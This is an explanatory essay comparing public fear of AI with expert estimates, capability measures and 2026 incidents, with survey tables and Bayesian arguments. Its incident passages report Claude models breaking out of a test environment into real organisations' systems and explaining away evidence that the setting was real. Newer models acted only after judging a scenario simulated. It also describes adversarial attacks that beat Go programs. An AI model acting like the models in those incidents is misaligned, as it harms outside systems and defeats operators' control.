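The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* describes a series in which Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

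The flaw has been difficult to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added examples of the cyclic attack to its training | A new version of the attack won 65% of games against the program of December 2023, and another won 56% against that of May 2024 |
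| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve | A new attacker won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender |
| A different type of neural network | The cyclic attack still worked |

The percentages come from different search settings, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. They do show that a program can learn to stop a known attack without recognising the general danger, which a novice can grasp after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at one setting but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

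*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about this research, lists five superhuman programs besides KataGo that lose to cyclic attacks, including Leela Zero and the Chinese program FineArt. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that another program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. Nobody outside DeepMind could test AlphaGo this way. The closest evidence is a separate experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, in which an attacker won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero at a moderate search setting.

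A machine with superhuman skill does extremely well against opponents who play normally, but it can still fail in rare, bizarre ways, especially when someone is looking for such a failure. This should mildly reassure anyone who imagines an unbeatable opponent, but worry anyone who would rely on such a machine, for example in financial trading or self-driving cars, two uses that Wang and colleagues mention. Someone who watched AlphaGo win and concluded that similar software could safely drive a car would have made a worse mistake than someone who felt uneasy.

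These findings may not apply to other AI systems, because Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo's flaw also went undetected through years of heavy use until an algorithm found it, so people may not find a dangerous system's weak points in time.

### A proof and a set of weaknesses

An unreliable machine can still produce reliable results if someone checks them. Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way in November 2026, though no person had read it. Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement,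 and several independent programs had checked the logic.

The proof is stronger evidence about the pace of AI than AlphaGo's win. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof followed about three months later. Unlike AlphaGo, Claude is also a general-purpose model.

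It is less clear what Claude could have done alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison between these months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results may be stronger evidence for someone worried about machines that work without people, although far fewer people will remember those results.

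The proof has no obvious harmful use. Mathematicians had long ago worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, so an attacker could have assumed it without a proof. So, like AlphaGo's win, the achievement is harmless, and any danger lies in what else the same model, or the next one, can do.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in practice. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, so every system that relies on it could share them. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

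Here the skill itself could be used to do harm, so many of the steps in the long argument from skill to danger are unnecessary. A model that can find such weaknesses could be dangerous without other skills, the ability to act in the world, or harmful aims of its own, because thieves and spies could use what it finds. The only open question is whether the safeguards will work. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding protections to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to newer encryption, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027.

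Bayes' rule also gives a different answer here than it did for AlphaGo, where the belief that the particular system was dangerous hardly moved. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 5% chance that an unreleased model could help to break widely used cryptography. Such a finding would be very unlikely if no model had this ability, so suppose it is 50 times as likely if one did. The estimate then rises from 5% to about 72%.

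It is harder to judge how dangerous the encryption flaws found by AI models are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts two American announcements from 2 December. In its own statement, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the flaws are serious but hard to exploit today. Outsiders cannot check this, or find out how much of the work the models did, because the details are secret. Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found flaws separately, which suggests that others could too, although it is unclear from the announcement whether the two found the same ones.

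The social media users who panicked about P versus NP and bank encryption after the Riemann proof had the wrong mathematical problem, but the cryptography news shows they were roughly right about what was at risk. The companies had probably found at least some of the weaknesses by then, though the news was not yet public.

### Dangerous skills without an audience

The public learned about the cryptographic weaknesses from a short written statement, not from watching a machine beat a champion codebreaker in a scored contest. This is likely to be typical of dangerous abilities.

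A company that stages a contest wants a famous human opponent and a task that has clear rules and harms no one, which made Go ideal. A contest in breaking into hospitals' computers would be illegal, and publicly demonstrating a new way to break encryption could teach the method to criminals. Companies therefore have good reasons to display harmless skills and keep quiet about harmful ones, so people who judge AI by its displays miss much of what they most need to know.

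Some dangerous systems are not especially skilled and would not impress an audience. A mediocre program that controls thousands of vehicles can do more harm than a brilliant one that can only choose Go moves. The difference is in what people have connected each program to, and a contest with a champion would not reveal this.

A period without alarming news is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some company has a model with a dangerous ability, and that if one does, there is a 10% chance the public would hear about it within a year. After a year without such news, Bayes' rule still gives about a 28% chance that such a model exists.

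## Public fear compared with expert estimates and recorded incidents

People can check a fear of flying against the number of crashes per million flights, but there is no comparable record for the fear that AI will destroy humanity, because that has never happened. The ten years without an AI catastrophe since AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance had been the same every year, that record would rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a yearly chance above about 26%. The chance has probably changed, since the systems of 2026 can do far more than AlphaGo.

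Researchers applying the four tests of tracking therefore have to compare public fear with expert estimates, measured capabilities and recorded incidents, each of which can be misleading.

### The available yardsticks

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They warn that the researchers, surveyed in October 2023, are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and some of the answers justify the warning. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Researchers put the first milestone 17 years away when they named a year for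 a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for given years.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many standard tests of AI capabilities into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models score higher when they pass harder tests. But the index measures only skill, not a model's access, aims or safeguards.

Incident records contain only what somebody has noticed and chosen to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases in which the company's Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and staff came across a fourth case in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Further checking had raised the count from three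 to four without the models having become more dangerous.

### Level: how much fear the estimates justify

The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Grace and colleagues worded the question three ways, and 41 to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10%. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The survey is getting old, and the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind it, mentions a 2024 wave with results still to come.

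Two newer panels considered other kinds of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The table also includes a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite.

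| Source | Who answered | Harm | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
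| Saeri and colleagues | Experts on this risk | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The last figure is the highest partly because it covers lesser harms. Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe includes a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. Their experts estimated at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from each of 18 risks if governments and companies took no new precautions.

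These answers are hard to reconcile with those of the other panel. The median expert questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, that is about 18% over five years, from all causes together. The experts in the Delphi study gave a higher probability to a single cause, for a harm with a much higher death toll or the same financial loss. The Delphi study also counted damage to democracy and other intangible harms, which may explain some of the difference, but the experts clearly disagree about the size of the danger even though they agree that it exists.

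The best-known estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In September he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he was supporting Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, as Gaydio reported, but worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

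Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years. That is roughly seven times the yearly risk implied by the panel's 10% by 2100, even though the panel's figure assumes rapid progress and includes disasters that most people would survive. Hubinger may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but people who expect a disaster are also more likely to choose a career preventing one. Some of his critics suspected him of marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

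*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists other prominent estimates of the chance of "doom", including those of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun (below 0.01%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%), at opposite ends of the range. The people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued against expecting superintelligence to remake society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, there should be more time to notice problems and respond than Hubinger expects.

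The disagreement is largely about whether AI that improves AI could advance too quickly for such a response. Researchers were already divided on a similar question in 2023, when their median estimate was about an even chance that an argument for a sudden, AI-driven acceleration of technology was broadly correct. But they gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of outperforming them at every task.

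Members of the public do not seem to expect more AI disasters than specialists do. They put the chance of one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public's estimates of extinction are less reliable. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that the answers depend on whether researchers ask for odds or percentages. The median answer in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was between 40 and 60% before the Harvard event, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are not typical of the public.

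Americans are much gloomier than experts about AI's more ordinary effects. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, who were found through lists of speakers and authors at AI conferences. About half of the public (51%) but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76%, compared with 24% of the public). The gap may come partly from experts' greater knowledge and partly from the fact that AI is more likely to provide their income than to replace their jobs.

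Even the lowest estimate in the table, a 0.38% chance of losing about 8 billion people, would justify serious concern because it amounts to an expected 30 million deaths. Widespread worry about human survival therefore passes the level test. Near-certainty that AI will destroy humanity fails it by the standards of most experts, though not all. The test can't be much more exact while specialists' estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

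### Timing: fear beside capabilities and incidents

AI researchers' forecasts give a rough idea of how much they learned in different years. In a 2016 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. By the 2022 survey, that date had moved only one year, to 2060. Over the next year, as ChatGPT spread, it moved 13 years closer, to 2047. American concern about AI jumped in the same period, so by this measure the public reacted at the right time.

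Researchers' estimates of the danger itself did not rise with public concern. Between 2022 and 2023, their mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new ones held similar views. Researchers apparently expected powerful AI sooner without thinking it would be more dangerous.

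Since then capabilities have risen while concern has barely moved. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was still 50% in June 2025, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *ICYMI*, and about the same a year later. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the score would have risen about 25 points between September 2024 and June 2026. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Better safeguards could have offset some of the added risk, and Pew's question could miss growing worry among people who were already concerned. But if risk has grown with capability, the flat trend means that public concern has not tracked it over time.

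The incidents of 2026 resemble what people fear more closely than a test score does. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days later. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes. In the four cases Anthropic found, the models were supposed to attack a practice target and had been told they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they entered real systems.

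Anthropic first thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It changed its mind in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment called the incidents serious but found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between models and no goals beyond the exercise. METR, an independent evaluator, is also due to investigate, which matters because a company has an interest in how people judge its failures.

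Newer models are not necessarily more dangerous. In a simulated version of the most worrying case, the model involved in the original took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

Public alarm did not match the timing of the incidents. The public could not have known about one January incident until September. The online panic that Axios describes also began in September, more than a month after the first disclosures, when Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and Hubinger backed it. The earlier incidents may have made Coxon's warning more believable, but millions of people reacted to an insider's accusation rather than to a new capability or the companies' first reports of the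 incidents.

Public fear does worse on timing than on the other three tests, because it follows news that often arrives late. Companies are partly responsible for this, since nobody can respond to an incident that the company involved has not yet found or disclosed.

### Object: what people fear and what experts fear

McClain and colleagues asked the public and AI experts about the same specific harms. The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned.

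| Concern | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The two groups differed most about jobs. 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. They also disagreed about which jobs were at risk. About three quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers, but 62% of the experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. If the experts are right, many people are worried about the wrong occupations. But people who present papers at AI conferences are not necessarily good judges of the labour market, and many have little reason to worry about their own jobs.

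The fear that people will misuse AI has more support. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that more Americans worried about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own. Saeri and colleagues gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, almost the same as dangerous capabilities. The concentration of power came next at 18.0%, and they gave false information a 12.8% chance. In the 2023 survey of researchers, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

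People already use AI-faked voices and images to commit fraud. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but these totals include crimes that involved no AI, so they don't measure how much AI added. The experts who advise the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI to contribute more to these losses from now on. Their median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

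Losing control of AI is a less remote fear than it was in 2016. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with interviews given by 100 people whom Time magazine had named as influential in AI. The public worried about AI getting out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation. Moreira and colleagues suspect that this talk draws attention away from making money. It could also be a response to the same worry, since people who fear losing control of AI have good reason to ask for rules. The 2026 incidents were limited, but they gave this fear a real basis, because models acted on outside systems against their operators' intentions.

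Some common fears have no clear measure to compare them with. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about half of 5,023 adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. The evidence on creativity from professional Go is mixed, because players found better new moves but converged on fewer openings.

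On the whole, the fears that Americans reported in 2026 pass the object test, unlike the fear of AlphaGo itself in 2016. The 2026 fears concern false information, misuse, effects on work, and systems that act on their own, all of which experts take seriously.

### Ranking: famous programs and dangerous ones

No pollster seems to have asked people in 2016 to rate AlphaGo against other AI systems, so any comparison of how much people feared each one relies on indirect evidence. AlphaGo had an enormous audience, and Korean editors wrote headlines about an AI phobia. Software that helped decide who got a loan or which news people read could affect their lives far more directly, but it had no comparable audience. If fear followed attention, people feared AlphaGo too much relative to such software. But the gap may have been smaller than the coverage suggests, because fear was uncommon in Korean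 comments about any of the AI events of 2016 and 2017, including the AlphaGo match.

People seem to have corrected this mistake. Go players use KataGo mainly for study, and its occasional matches against professionals do not cause national alarm.

Specialists worry about AI systems that give the public little to watch. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause a major AI disaster, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The public might not notice a fault in the software that balances an electricity grid until the power failed.

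People also worry about AI for reasons other than displays of superhuman skill. In July 2026, in the weeks when the first incidents became public, Americans held nationwide protests against data centres, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Saeri and colleagues found that experts also took this kind of danger seriously. Environmental harm was one of five risks that experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

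Experts do not rank risks consistently either. Excessive reliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts in the Delphi study picked their three greatest concerns, but 20th when specialists rated the severity of each risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that some risks stand out more to people from outside the field. Experts may thus use the same mental shortcuts as everyone else when judging risks outside their own subject.

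In March 2016, the public probably did not fear the riskiest systems most, but there is little evidence. The results for 2026 are mixed. A proper test would ask the same people how much they fear each system on a list, from a Go program to the software in a power station, and compare their ranking with that of safety specialists.

### Swayed by drama, or right early

Both the timing and the trigger of the September panic support the view that dramatic events drive public fear. Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Such figures had been public for years, but millions of people discovered them only when a resignation went viral. Less dramatic views get less attention. Prospect called Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, important but "much less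 hyped" than the warnings it appeared among. In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed thought that public concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

In the week of the match, a large minority of Britons told pollsters they feared AI would destroy humanity. One argument that this early worry was defensible is that many specialists already considered such an outcome possible. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave about a one in three chance that machines with human-level or greater intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. In 2016 the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

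Specialists' views have since moved closer to the public's. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The methods behind AlphaGo also proved important far beyond Go, as some viewers had feared.

Early fear of AI does not by itself show that people were tracking its risk, because someone who fears every new machine will also fear the one that turns out to be dangerous. To tell foresight from general nervousness, researchers would need to know whether the people who feared AI in 2016 were calmer about technologies that proved harmless. They would also need to know why people were afraid, since a viewer who inferred faster progress from AlphaGo's win could give a pollster the same answer as one who was merely reminded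 of a film.

The two accounts explain different things, so they can both be right. Dramatic events explain fairly well when people become afraid, but not why American concern has stayed near its 2023 level.

### When fear and risk affect each other

Agreement between the public and experts is weaker evidence if the public got its opinion from experts. A person who worries about extinction because Hinton does adds no evidence beyond Hinton's own judgement. It is still sensible for laypeople to defer to experts if the experts they hear from are typical of their field.

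The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, became famous partly because experts had signed it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted 143 people, mostly early signatories, and received contributions from 37, including 21 interviews. Most of these signatories did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They had signed to slow a commercial race, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small, but it suggests that many signatories did not have the fear of doom that readers might infer from their signatures.

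Other experts are alarmed. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress that people could make safe, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, according to Semafor. His reputation for moderation made his warning more informative than one from a lifelong pessimist. But Semafor's headline about "top AI pioneers" is little evidence of how many of his colleagues agree, and the experts surveyed by McClain and colleagues were much calmer than the public.

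Fear can also change the risk, since the danger should fall if public pressure leads to good rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's statement in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who supported AI regulation. The experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, or about 12% if practical precautions were taken.

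This makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a fear was justified. Suppose public pressure led to those precautions and no catastrophe had happened by 2030. Critics might then call the fear exaggerated, even though it had led to precautions that removed almost half of the risk. Supporters might credit the precautions, but there was a 78.5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe without them. A fair judgment would compare the fear with the risk when people became afraid, before their response changed it.

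However, fear can also lead to haste instead of caution. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers or states, in which each hurries to avoid being overtaken, at 16.6%. Fear of falling behind after AlphaGo's win likewise led South Korea's government to promise more spending on AI.
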